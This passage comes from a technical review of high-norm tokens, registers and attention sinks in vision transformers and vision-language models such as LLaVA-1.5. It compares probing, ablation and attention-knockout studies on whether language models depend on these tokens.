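| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The result for global content holds in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, where classifying the image from a high-norm token is about 10 points more accurate than from an ordinary one. This advantage nearly vanishes in DINOv2-S, which is a useful control because it has no separate group of long vectors. For DINOv2-G, the advantage is 18 points in the replication and 3 in the original paper. The high-norm scores are nearly the same in both, so most of the difference is in the scores for ordinary tokens. The replication trained its classifiers on only 200,000 images, which may have contributed to the difference.

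The evidence about local content is weaker. In OpenCLIP-B, a probe predicted the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones, but its average error on high-norm tokens was 6.4 grid steps, worse than the 5.4 from always guessing the centre. The pattern was reversed in DeiT3-M, with fewer exact predictions but smaller errors for high-norm tokens. The probe did so badly on all tokens in both models that these differences mean little. Pixel reconstruction gave a clearer result, with errors 72 per cent higher for high-norm tokens than for ordinary ones in OpenCLIP-B and 88 per cent higher in DeiT3-M.

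Size doesn't determine which encoders develop these tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in the small DeiT3-S but not in DINOv2-S or DINOv2-B, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. They also found that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as in DINOv2-L, so a bright spot in an attention map doesn't prove the presence of a high-norm token. High-norm tokens also don't always classify images better than ordinary ones. In PVT-b2, an encoder that shrinks its grid of patches in stages, they were less accurate (63.5 against 69.3 per cent).

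### The neurons that trigger high norms

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the step that produces the high norms. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the largest patch norm jumps after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Each neuron in this step adds a fixed vector to the token, scaled by the neuron's activation. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer consistently fired strongly at the high-norm positions across images.

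To find such neurons automatically, the researchers scored neuron $n$ of layer $l$ by its average activation at high-norm positions:

$$s(l,n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{l,n}(I_i, p)$$

$O_i$ is the set of high-norm positions in image $I_i$, $M$ is the number of images, and $a_{l,n}(I_i,p)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at position $p$ of that image. The register neurons are the ten highest-scoring neurons in OpenCLIP and the 45 highest-scoring in DINOv2-L.

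They then tested whether these neurons cause the high norms. For each one, they copied its highest activation in the image to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen position, and by choosing several positions they could arrange the high-norm tokens in a heart shape. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' activation values.

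Jiang and colleagues used the same edit to move high norms off the image patches without retraining. They appended a token of zeros, which they call a test-time register, to the sequence and moved the neurons' activity there. In DINOv2-L, a probe on this token reached 84.5 per cent on ImageNet, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch token. Deleting the neurons' activity instead of moving it lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching images to category names by about 20 per cent. The encoder evidently needs the large activations somewhere in the sequence, but they don't have to be on a patch.

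Moving the high norms also gives causal evidence about how they affect local content. CLIP can misclassify an object when a misleading word is written on it, and on about 1,000 such images it chose the written label 50.5 per cent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches containing the word, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they covered the word's pixels with their average colour (7.6 per cent). A high norm can therefore erase the effect of a patch's content on CLIP's final output. If one lands on a small object, the object's tokens may lose their content in the same way, though high-norm tokens usually land on background.

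### Learned registers and object discovery

Darcet and colleagues had already proposed a remedy that requires retraining the encoder. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, with learned starting values to the patch sequence and discarded them at the output. The encoder can use the registers instead of the patch tokens for global information. One register was enough to remove the visible spikes, and the four they normally used add less than 2 per cent to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026), an encoder design, includes four registers by default.

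In tests on DINOv2, registers took over the role of high-norm tokens and left ordinary tokens largely unchanged. On the Aircraft dataset, a probe on a high-norm token scored 73.3 per cent in a model without registers, and a probe on the register scored 71.1 per cent in a model with one. Probes on ordinary tokens scored 15.5 per cent without a register and 14.5 per cent with one. Registers therefore repair the few overwritten patches but don't make the other patch tokens noticeably more local.

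To test whether adding registers helps to find objects, Darcet and colleagues used LOST, a method that draws a box around an object without training labels. LOST compares all the patch tokens, starts from the one that resembles the fewest others, and adds similar patches around it. An unusual token in the background can therefore make it start from the wrong place. The table shows the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly, before and after adding registers.

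| Encoder | Type of register | Pascal VOC 2007 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Learned | 35.3 to 55.4 | 26.9 to 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | Learned | 11.7 to 27.1 | 10.7 to 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | Learned | 38.8 to 37.1 | 31.0 to 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | Test-time | 32.2 to 53.8 | 25.4 to 41.9 |
| OpenCLIP | Test-time | 30.8 to 30.9 | 23.4 to 23.6 |

DINOv2 gained about 20 points on Pascal VOC from either type of register. OpenCLIP gained nothing from test-time registers and lost a few points with learned ones. Darcet and colleagues attribute the OpenCLIP result to the vectors they gave LOST. They used OpenCLIP's values, the vectors that attention adds together, and the step that computes them already filters out the high-norm content. The result is weak evidence about whether high-norm tokens would harm a system that uses the token vectors directly, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

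### What registers hold

Registers hold much of the same information as the class token. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on the class token and the average patch token of DINOv2, with and without the registers. Adding the registers changed accuracy from 82.3 to 82.1 per cent in the small model, from 85.1 to 84.9 in the base model and from 86.6 to 86.7 in the large one. Jiang and colleagues found that a single register is enough to classify most images, but the register adds nothing to what the classifier can already get from the other tokens. LLaVA-1.5 passes only patch tokens to its language model, so the class token can't make high-norm tokens redundant there.

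Global information also includes more than the name of the main object. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a network to rebuild images from DINOv2's four registers alone. The rebuilt images kept some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. In a separate probe, adding registers to the average patch token raised the share of variance explained from 0.735 to 0.820 for the image's mean colour, but only from 0.038 to 0.068 for coarse variation across the image. Drexlin and colleagues point out that such scores measure what the readout can access, which may be less than the tokens contain.

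Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that registers can also separate the patches from the encoder's summary. In the last layer of DINOv2 with registers, the class token adds up vectors from patches and registers. They blocked its attention to one group at a time and compared the result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment:

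$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\text{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is the output for one image, with the mean subtracted. The score is close to 1 if the same images have similar outputs in both versions of the encoder. In the small and base models, the output from patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. This was no longer true in the large and giant models, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to the normal output. So a clean attention map over a dog doesn't show that a large encoder took its summary from the dog's patches. If a vision-language model discards the registers of such an encoder, it discards much of the information that goes into that summary.

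Lappe and Giese also resolved a disagreement over whether high-norm tokens depend on the image, finding that they do. Wang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that they don't, because these tokens point in nearly the same direction for every image. The longest register in the giant model has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few huge entries dominate that figure. For example, if two vectors share one entry of 300 and their remaining entries form perpendicular parts of length 10, their cosine similarity is 90,000 / 90,100, or 0.9989, although everything outside the shared entry differs. The encoder rescales its vectors before attention, which shrinks the huge entries and lets the others contribute.

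### Local and global features in CLIP

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied CLIP itself in *Beyond Semantics*, which shares its short title with the earlier paper on shuffling LLaVA-1.5's tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For the 336-pixel CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the dictionary has 32,768 features, of which about 30 are active for a typical token.

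They sorted the features by how far their activity moves when the picture shifts slightly. They enlarged each image by one patch in both directions and took two crops, one patch apart diagonally. The crops share a region of 23 by 23 patches with identical pixels. For each feature $j$, they compared its maps of activity in that region, $M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$, over the five images that activated it most:

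$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5 \times 23\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\left(M_{j,1}^{(m)}, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\right)$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance that activity must travel to turn one map into the other. Ro and colleagues called a feature global if its score exceeded 0.13, which corresponds to moving about 4.2 patches. By this rule, 10,445 of the features are global.

High-norm tokens moved a lot in the same test. The class token's attention to them shifted by 5.2 patches on average, compared with 1.5 for its attention to other tokens, even though the pixels were identical. Whether a patch becomes a high-norm token therefore depends on its position in the grid and the rest of the image as well as its content.

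Global features were about 19 times as active on high-norm tokens as on ordinary ones. This is partly circular, because high-norm tokens change position, so any feature that fires mainly on them will count as global whatever it represents. High-norm tokens in LLaVA-1.5's encoder aren't purely global, since local features were also more active on them than on ordinary tokens (89.3 against 50.9). In the lower-resolution CLIP-L/14, local features were less active on high-norm tokens.

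The researchers avoided the circularity by subtracting one group of features from all the patch tokens and training new probes on the result.

| Features removed from CLIP-L/14-336px | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mean IoU, %) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| Global | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| Local | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Segmentation, which labels every pixel with a category, needs information about an object to be in the patches that show it. Its score fell by more than a third without the local features and only slightly without the global ones. This is good evidence that the encoder stores object information in ordinary tokens at the object's location. Surprisingly, classification improved after either removal. Each score is the best of five training runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

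Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree that high-norm tokens hold global content. Using sparse autoencoders, they linked these tokens to texture and background, and removing the five most active features lowered the similarity of the encoder's later representations by only 0.31 per cent. But they studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so they took the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the highest norms. They also labelled each feature by looking at the patches where it fires. High-norm tokens sit on background, so this method would label their features "background" even if the token vectors described the whole scene.

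### Which of these encoders feed vision-language models

The most striking numbers come from DINOv2, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use. Ro and colleagues provide the closest evidence for LLaVA-1.5 because they analysed its image encoder. They took their features from the encoder's final layer, one layer after the one LLaVA-1.5 uses, but in the shift test they identified high-norm tokens at that earlier layer.

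Jiang and colleagues found 100 register neurons in the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a related open model. When they moved these neurons' activity to an extra token and did not pass that token to the language model, the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

PaliGemma and Gemma 3 use SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions. Ro and colleagues tested its successor, SigLIP2, and found the same instability. Attention to high-norm tokens moved by 7.2 patches, and attention to other tokens moved by 3.8. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 have their own encoders, which these studies didn't examine and which may not produce high-norm tokens.

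## Whether the language model relies on high-norm tokens

Probes on image encoders show that a single high-norm token can often identify a whole image, so a language model could in principle answer from these tokens. Researchers have tested whether it does by removing the tokens, by keeping only those tokens, and by measuring the model's attention to them. The results conflict, and the two groups that disagree most both tested LLaVA-1.5 7B.

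### Removing the high-norm tokens

Neo and colleagues ablated high-norm tokens, which they defined as visual tokens with a norm more than two standard deviations above the mean. LLaVA-1.5 had an average of 3.1 per image. Replacing them with the average token made 5.1 per cent of the model's correct descriptions incorrect, along with 3.3 per cent of its correct short answers and none of its correct yes/no answers. Judging by the rounding, these are probably two of 39 descriptions and three of 90 short answers. Replacing ten random tokens made 4.9 per cent of the correct descriptions incorrect.

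LLaVA-Phi, which had a larger sample, lost 7.6 per cent of its descriptions without the high-norm tokens, about twice the 3.7 per cent it lost without five random tokens. High-norm tokens may therefore matter more to a description than random ones do, though the paper gives the number of high-norm tokens only for LLaVA-1.5. The effect is small next to the 47.5 per cent lost without the object's own tokens, and the yes/no answers again didn't change.

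Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the same selection rule and also tested bounding boxes. The table shows each model's score, in per cent, before and after the ablation.

| Model | Tokens replaced | Naming | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1% | 58.1 to 59.5 | 35.3 to 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1% | 65.3 to 65.0 | 47.0 to 46.5 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 4% of each view | 83.3 to 83.4 | 72.6 to 72.6 |

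The largest change is a 1.4-point improvement. These models can name an object and draw a box around it without their high-norm tokens. This contradicts the strong version of the summary hypothesis, in which the language model gets its knowledge of objects mainly from these tokens.

The experiments provide much less evidence about other uses of high-norm tokens. Both groups kept only objects that a model could not name once the object's pixels were gone, so every question depended on local evidence. Neither group asked the models whether a photograph was taken indoors or what kind of place it showed. High-norm tokens could also duplicate information in other tokens, and removing one copy has little effect while another remains, as InternVL-3.5's two views of an object showed.

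### The case that high-norm tokens summarise the image

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Wan-Cyuan Fan et al., 2025) argues that high-norm tokens are useful in vision-language models, while the EmbedLens study (Yingqi Fan et al.) reaches the opposite conclusion. Luo and colleagues call the tokens ViT sinks, after the vision transformer that produces them. A sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the question is. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, most tokens have a norm below 60 in the encoder, and three to five per image have a norm above 100.

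Across 1,000 image-question pairs, each high-norm token received 1.13 per cent of the attention from the model's output tokens, against 0.15 per cent for an ordinary token. A separate group of sinks that form inside the language model received 1.27 per cent each. These figures add up to 100 per cent if an image has about four high-norm tokens and seven of the other sinks, so they are probably shares of the attention that goes to the image alone. If so, the high-norm tokens together receive only about 4.5 per cent of this attention, and ordinary tokens receive about 87 per cent.

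To see what visual tokens contain, Luo and colleagues passed them through the language model with attention to other visual tokens blocked, and read the output as words. They used 300 images whose main object was a cat and 300 whose main object was a person. High-norm tokens mostly decoded to "cat" in the first set and "person" in the second, while ordinary tokens produced far fewer related words. This comparison favours the high-norm tokens, because most ordinary tokens don't lie on the main object. But the words from the high-norm tokens did change with the picture, so these tokens are not the same for every image.

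They also trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors. For each COCO image, they averaged the high-norm tokens into one vector and five random ordinary tokens into another. The table shows the probes' accuracy for CLIP, in per cent.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class (ten options) | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Brightness level | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
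| Number of objects, one to four | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 |

The high-norm tokens encode what the object is and how bright the scene is, but almost nothing about where the object is. A model that relied on them could therefore name the main object but not draw a box around it.

### Answering from high-norm tokens alone

In the most direct test, Luo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 7B either the high-norm tokens alone or all the other image tokens. They took 600 questions from standard benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question concerned the image as a whole. They report that the model did well on "global" questions with only the high-norm tokens, and that removing those tokens helped on "local" ones.

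The label "global" can mislead, because they assigned it to images of low complexity, whatever the question. Some of their benchmarks include maths and science problems with diagrams, and a language model can answer some of these from the text alone. Measuring how much the high-norm tokens contribute therefore requires a run with no image tokens.

The high-norm tokens were clearly not enough for questions about layout. LLaVA-1.5 7B's score on the position questions of MME, a yes/no benchmark, fell from 133 to 55, and its counting score fell from 160 to 60. MME asks two questions per image and adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200 and guessing scores about 75.

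The guessing baseline also weakens some of the evidence that the language model relies on high-norm tokens. Luo and colleagues trained a version of the model with separate projectors for high-norm and ordinary tokens. On MME's code-reasoning questions, it scored 72.5 with only the high-norm tokens, 57.5 with only the ordinary ones and 55.0 with both. All three scores are at or below the level of guessing, so the differences don't show that high-norm tokens help a model read code.

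On MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with pictures, the retrained model answered 28.9 per cent of the geometry questions correctly with high-norm tokens alone, compared with 21.8 per cent with ordinary tokens alone and 23.4 per cent with both. For algebra the figures were 31.0, 23.8 and 26.7 per cent. The logic score rose from 13.5 to 21.6 per cent, but these percentages fit a set of only 37 questions, so the rise is from five correct answers to eight. Oddly, adding about 570 ordinary tokens to the high-norm ones lowered the scores. Perhaps the high-norm tokens hold a compact summary that the other tokens obscure, or perhaps the model does better on these questions when it sees less of the picture. Testing the model with four average tokens instead of the four high-norm ones would distinguish these explanations.

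In LLaVA-1.5, separate projectors and a module that weights high-norm and other image tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks only from 56.55 to 56.59. Moving the high-norm tokens to the front of the image sequence, where the causal mask lets every later token attend to them, raised MathVista scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points in four other models.

### The case that they are interchangeable placeholders

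Fan and colleagues studied the same model and concluded that high-norm tokens carry no useful information about the image. They grouped LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens at the language model's input by cosine similarity, using 10,000 COCO images, and described three kinds:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly the same vector in every image. Some are the encoder's high-norm tokens, and others become sinks inside the language model.
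- **Dead tokens** are a single large cluster, about 30 per cent of the image. They resemble each other within and between images, match no meaningful words and attract little attention.
- **Alive tokens** are the rest, about 60 per cent. They lie closer to the vectors for words and differ from image to image.

The first two groups together make up the roughly 40 per cent of tokens claimed to carry no image-specific content. In LLaVA-1.5, that is about 230 of the 576 tokens.

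They averaged the high-norm token vectors within each image and compared these averages across 1,000 images, finding a cosine similarity above 0.99. They also found that the language model makes little use of these tokens. They then removed each group of tokens at the input. The table gives the average score across tests of general questions, text reading, locating described objects and resisting false suggestions.

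| Tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5 7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| High-norm tokens from the encoder | 52.8 |
| Sinks formed in the language model | 52.7 |
| Both kinds of sink | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 53.7 |
| As many tokens, chosen at random from the others | 50.1 |

Removing the dead tokens did not hurt performance, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it by 2.6 points. This control makes the result for dead tokens much more convincing than the result for sinks, because removing a handful of tokens rarely changes a benchmark average, whatever those tokens contain.

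The dead tokens may come from padding. If LLaVA-1.5 pads photographs to a square, the blank border could fill about a quarter of a typical image's tokens with nearly identical, meaningless vectors that recur from image to image. Fan and colleagues didn't find the pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, which don't pad to a square in the same way. Counting dead tokens in photographs that are already square would test this inference. If it is right, much of the 40 per cent reflects how LLaVA prepares images and is little evidence of how encoders represent objects. Either way, the figure applies to LLaVA-1.5 and shouldn't be extended to newer models.

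Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, re-examined the token groups in LLaVA-1.5 7B and found that the earlier study had misclassified a substantial part of the language model's own sinks as alive tokens. That study gave each group a reference word, such as "igh" for the high-norm tokens and "jav" for the other sinks, and assigned a token to a group if its nearest vocabulary entry was that word. It used the same rule to choose which sinks to remove, so its removal test probably left some of them in place.

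They also found that high-norm tokens receive high attention in the language model's early layers, which supports Luo and colleagues on that point. When they removed some visual tokens but always kept one group, keeping the sink or dead tokens sometimes maintained or raised scores.

Developers have built methods on both accounts. *SinkPruner* (2026) describes a way to discard visual tokens that treats high-norm ones as redundant. *YARD* (2026) describes a method for reducing invented objects that uses a register token as a deliberately vague version of the image, on the assumption that the token keeps the scene's coarse meaning but loses local detail.

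### How much the definitions explain

The groups don't select the same tokens. The sinks that form inside the language model come from a definition in *See What You Are Told* (2025), where Kang and colleagues identified them by a few unusually large entries in the hidden state. For a model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, as LLaVA-1.5 7B is, the score for a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries is

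$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{r=1}^{D} x_r^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a score of 20 means that one entry accounts for nearly a tenth of the squared length.

| Used by | Where the vector is measured | Rule | Tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues, Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Input of the language model | Norm over two standard deviations above the mean | 3.1, or about 1% |
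| Fan and colleagues | Last layer of CLIP | Norm above 75 | Not given |
| Luo and colleagues | Image encoder | Norm above 100 (35 to 120 in other models) | 3 to 5 |
| *See What You Are Told* | Inside the language model | Score of at least 20 | About 7 (inferred above) |

The difference between thresholds of 75 and 100 probably matters little. Luo and colleagues describe norms dropping sharply, for example from 177.7 to 47.5, so both thresholds fall in the empty range between the groups. When they trained small models with thresholds from 80 to 120, scores on MME changed by less than 0.2 per cent. The choice of layer may matter more, because they found the high-norm signal weaker in the encoder's final layer, where the threshold of 75 applies, than in the second-to-last layer, which LLaVA-1.5 uses.

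The two-standard-deviation rule has a different weakness, because it selects some tokens from almost any image, even one without a distinct group of long vectors. In InternVL-3.5 it selected 4 per cent of the tokens, more than the 2.3 per cent expected from a normal distribution. The null result for that model may therefore concern ordinary tokens that are slightly longer than the rest. The rule also uses lengths measured after the projector, which may change the order of the tokens by length.

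The definition based on hidden-state entries selects a different group of tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the encoder's high-norm tokens have their largest entries at positions 982, 2494 and 3263, not at 1415 and 2533, so a result about one group doesn't carry over to the other. Confusing the two groups explains some of the contradictory claims about "visual sinks", but not the main dispute, because both sides tested the encoder's high-norm tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

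### Attention without use

High attention to a token is weak evidence that the model uses the token's information. Attention weights depend on how well one token's query matches other tokens' keys, and they must sum to one, so an attention head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is useful. It can put that weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output.

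The language model relies little on the sinks that form inside it. When Kang and colleagues blocked text from attending to these sinks, performance changed little, but blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. *VisiPruner* (2025), which shares some authors with EmbedLens, gives an example where the visual sinks held 5.3 per cent of the attention and had small value vectors. After their removal, sinks in the system prompt gained 5.1 percentage points of attention, almost the whole amount.

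Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, extended this to ten newer models, none with a CLIP-based LLaVA design. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention and lay outside the object in question. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models. Sinks received 2 per cent of the attention to the image in the first and 24 per cent in the second, so the language model largely determines whether such sinks appear.

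They also edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer resembled the key of the main text sink. In four models, the text sink's share of attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The norm of a token's hidden state did not reliably identify sinks. Its AUC averaged 0.80 across the seven models with sinks, but was only 0.25 in the worst case, where most sinks had smaller norms than other tokens.

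Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, so question tokens can't attend to the text sink there, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of what attention adds in those layers, so the model does rely on them. *CAPA* (2026) also divides visual sinks into those that contribute almost nothing and those that contribute a lot. Each model has to be tested separately, by measuring what its sinks add rather than how much attention they receive.

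The attention figure of 1.13 per cent is not enough on its own to determine whether LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder's high-norm tokens. The word-decoding and probing results are better evidence because they concern what the tokens contain.

### Nearly identical vectors can differ in useful ways

The high-norm tokens could still hold information specific to an image despite a cosine similarity above 0.99. Lappe and Giese showed, for DINOv2's registers, that a large shared part can hide differences between images. The following example applies this reasoning to the averages that the EmbedLens study compared, and is not a measurement from any of these papers.

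Suppose every high-norm token is the sum of a shared vector $s$ of length 10, the same in all images, and an image-specific vector of length 1. Call the image-specific parts $u_A$ for a photograph of a cat and $u_B$ for a photograph of a street, and let $s$, $u_A$ and $u_B$ be perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between the two tokens is then

$$\frac{(s+u_A)\cdot(s+u_B)}{\lVert s+u_A\rVert\,\lVert s+u_B\rVert} = \frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990$$

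A later layer can still separate the two tokens easily by multiplying each by a matrix $W$ that maps the shared part $s$ to zero. This leaves $Wu_A$ for the cat and $Wu_B$ for the street.

Averaging the high-norm tokens within each image raises the similarity further. If each image has four such tokens, and their image-specific parts are also perpendicular to one another, averaging keeps the shared part at length 10 but shrinks the image-specific part to 0.5. The similarity between two images is then 100/100.25, or 0.998. Fan and colleagues compared such averages, so their figure may overstate how alike the individual tokens are.

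Because high-norm tokens are long, a small difference in their direction can be a large difference in absolute terms. In a token with a norm of 177.7, the same proportions give an image-specific part with a norm of about 17.7, more than a third of the norm of an ordinary token (47.5). Subtracting the average high-norm token before computing the similarity would remove the shared part, and the cosine in this example would drop to roughly zero.

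The example shows only that nearly identical vectors can still hold useful content. The probes suggest that this is true of CLIP's high-norm tokens. A classifier given the average of each image's high-norm tokens picked the right object class 86.5 per cent of the time, which it couldn't have done if those tokens held nothing about the image.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement may come from studies testing different claims. Feeding the model only high-norm tokens tests whether they are sufficient, while removing them tests whether they are necessary, and they could be sufficient without being necessary.

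The results in *To Sink or Not to Sink* are compatible with this. When the retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B lost its high-norm tokens, its geometry score fell from 23.4 to 21.8 per cent, its algebra score fell from 26.7 to 23.8, and its logic score didn't change. So removal lowered scores only slightly, even on the questions where the high-norm tokens did best alone. The removal test by Fan and colleagues included neither MathVista nor MME's reasoning questions, so it would not have shown a loss of this kind.

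Swapping tokens between images would test more directly whether the language model uses the high-norm ones. Researchers could take two photographs that differ in a global property, such as a kitchen and a beach, and replace the high-norm tokens of one with those of the other at the language model's input. They would leave the ordinary tokens unchanged and ask what kind of place the picture shows. The answers should stay the same if the high-norm tokens are placeholders, but some should switch to the other photograph's scene if the model relies on those tokens as a summary. Swapping the same number of ordinary tokens would serve as a control.

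Repeating the swap with the ordinary tokens replaced by averages would test the sufficiency claim. If the model uses the high-norm tokens, it should describe the scene they came from, whereas if it is answering from the question alone, it should give the same answer for both sets. Neither group has reported this test, which both could run on LLaVA-1.5 7B with a single agreed threshold.

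## Whether object information leaves its tokens from layer to layer

Removing tokens at the language model's input shows that the model needs the dog's tokens at some point, but not whether it still needs them at layer 20 or has already copied their information elsewhere.

Attention could copy information about the dog into other image tokens, such as those in the rows below it, or into the text after the image, which consists of the question and the final position, whose vector produces the answer. Copying doesn't remove the information from the dog's tokens, because attention changes only the position that attends. Those tokens may therefore hold information about the dog at every layer, though whether the answer still depends on them changes with depth.

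### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Much of the evidence comes from attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used on text models in 2023. In each layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score between the two positions and $M_{ij}$ is the mask. Knockout sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs, as the causal mask does for later positions, and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If the final position gave 2 per cent of its attention to the dog's tokens, every other weight would rise by a factor of 1/0.98. The dog's tokens stay in the sequence, and any position outside the block can still attend to them.

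Neo and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-1.5 with their 100 hand-written short questions, and the model probably answered 90 of them correctly before any intervention. The researchers blocked attention in windows of about ten layers, and then in all layers at once.

### Looking for a summary in the last row

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu et al., 2024) studied questions that require factual recall. According to Neo and colleagues, its analysis suggested that a consistent subset of late visual tokens may hold a summary of the image. The causal mask would allow this, since later tokens can attend to earlier ones. In LLaVA-1.5, the last row of the image is tokens 552 to 575.

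Neo and colleagues tested the idea by blocking attention from the object tokens and their one-token buffer to the last row, and then from all other visual tokens to the last row. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 of its original value, whether they blocked any single window of layers or all layers. Results were similar for LLaVA-Phi.

With no losses in about 90 answers, the true loss could still be around 3 per cent, but knocking out a summary that the model depended on would have had a much larger effect. However, knockout inside the language model doesn't remove anything that the image encoder had already put in the last row. The test could also miss a backup summary that the model doesn't need as long as the final position can attend to the object directly. Basu and colleagues may still be right about factual questions, which Neo and colleagues didn't test.

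### Training models without exchange among image tokens

A broader test is to stop the language model from updating image tokens. Fan and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the first, attention no longer changed the image tokens, and in the second, the feed-forward step no longer did. Text could still attend to the image in both. In the third, the image tokens skipped the first layers and joined at layer 10. The table gives average benchmark scores.

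| Version of LLaVA-1.5 7B | General questions | Reading text | Locating described objects | Resisting false suggestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention updates to visual tokens | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward updates to visual tokens | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Visual tokens join at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

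In the two versions without updates, scores on general questions hardly changed, resistance to false suggestions improved slightly, and text reading became slightly worse. But without attention updates, the score fell by almost a third on RefCOCO, a benchmark in which a model must return the bounding box of a described object. In the third version, every score fell by about one or two points.

These results come from modified models that had further training, so they show that a model can learn to work without the updates, but not that the original LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use them. The drop on RefCOCO also doesn't show that object information reaches other parts of the image, because tokens may be exchanging it within the object or gaining the row and column information that linear probes find only after several layers.

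In Gemma 4 12B, object information may actually move among the image tokens. The model has no image encoder, so its image tokens enter the language model after a single linear projection. In a study described in full at the end of this section, restoring 74 selected tokens at the projection had as much effect as restoring 22 at an early layer of the language model. The useful information had apparently become concentrated in fewer tokens by that layer. The researchers suggest that Gemma's first layers do part of an encoder's work, though they studied only one model without an encoder.

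### Image tokens that change little with depth

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, studied models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. One of their measures was the entropy of all the image tokens at a layer. If $Z_l$ is the matrix with one token vector per row, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $Z_l^\top Z_l$ scaled to sum to one, the entropy is

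$$S(Z_l) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

A low value means that the vectors vary along only a few directions. After a few layers, this measure stayed within a narrow range for image tokens but kept fluctuating for text tokens. Two other measures, the dimension of the token vectors and how sharply each token changes direction between layers, followed the same pattern.

The entropy can't show which tokens hold the information. Shuffling the rows of $Z_l$ leaves $Z_l^\top Z_l$ unchanged, so swapping the dog's vector with the sofa's wouldn't change the entropy. A stable value shows that the collection of vectors keeps its overall shape.

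Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the image tokens at a later layer with the same image's tokens from an earlier layer. The resulting captions had a semantic similarity of about 1.0 to the originals, however large the gap between the layers. When they did the same with text tokens, the captions changed more as the gap grew.

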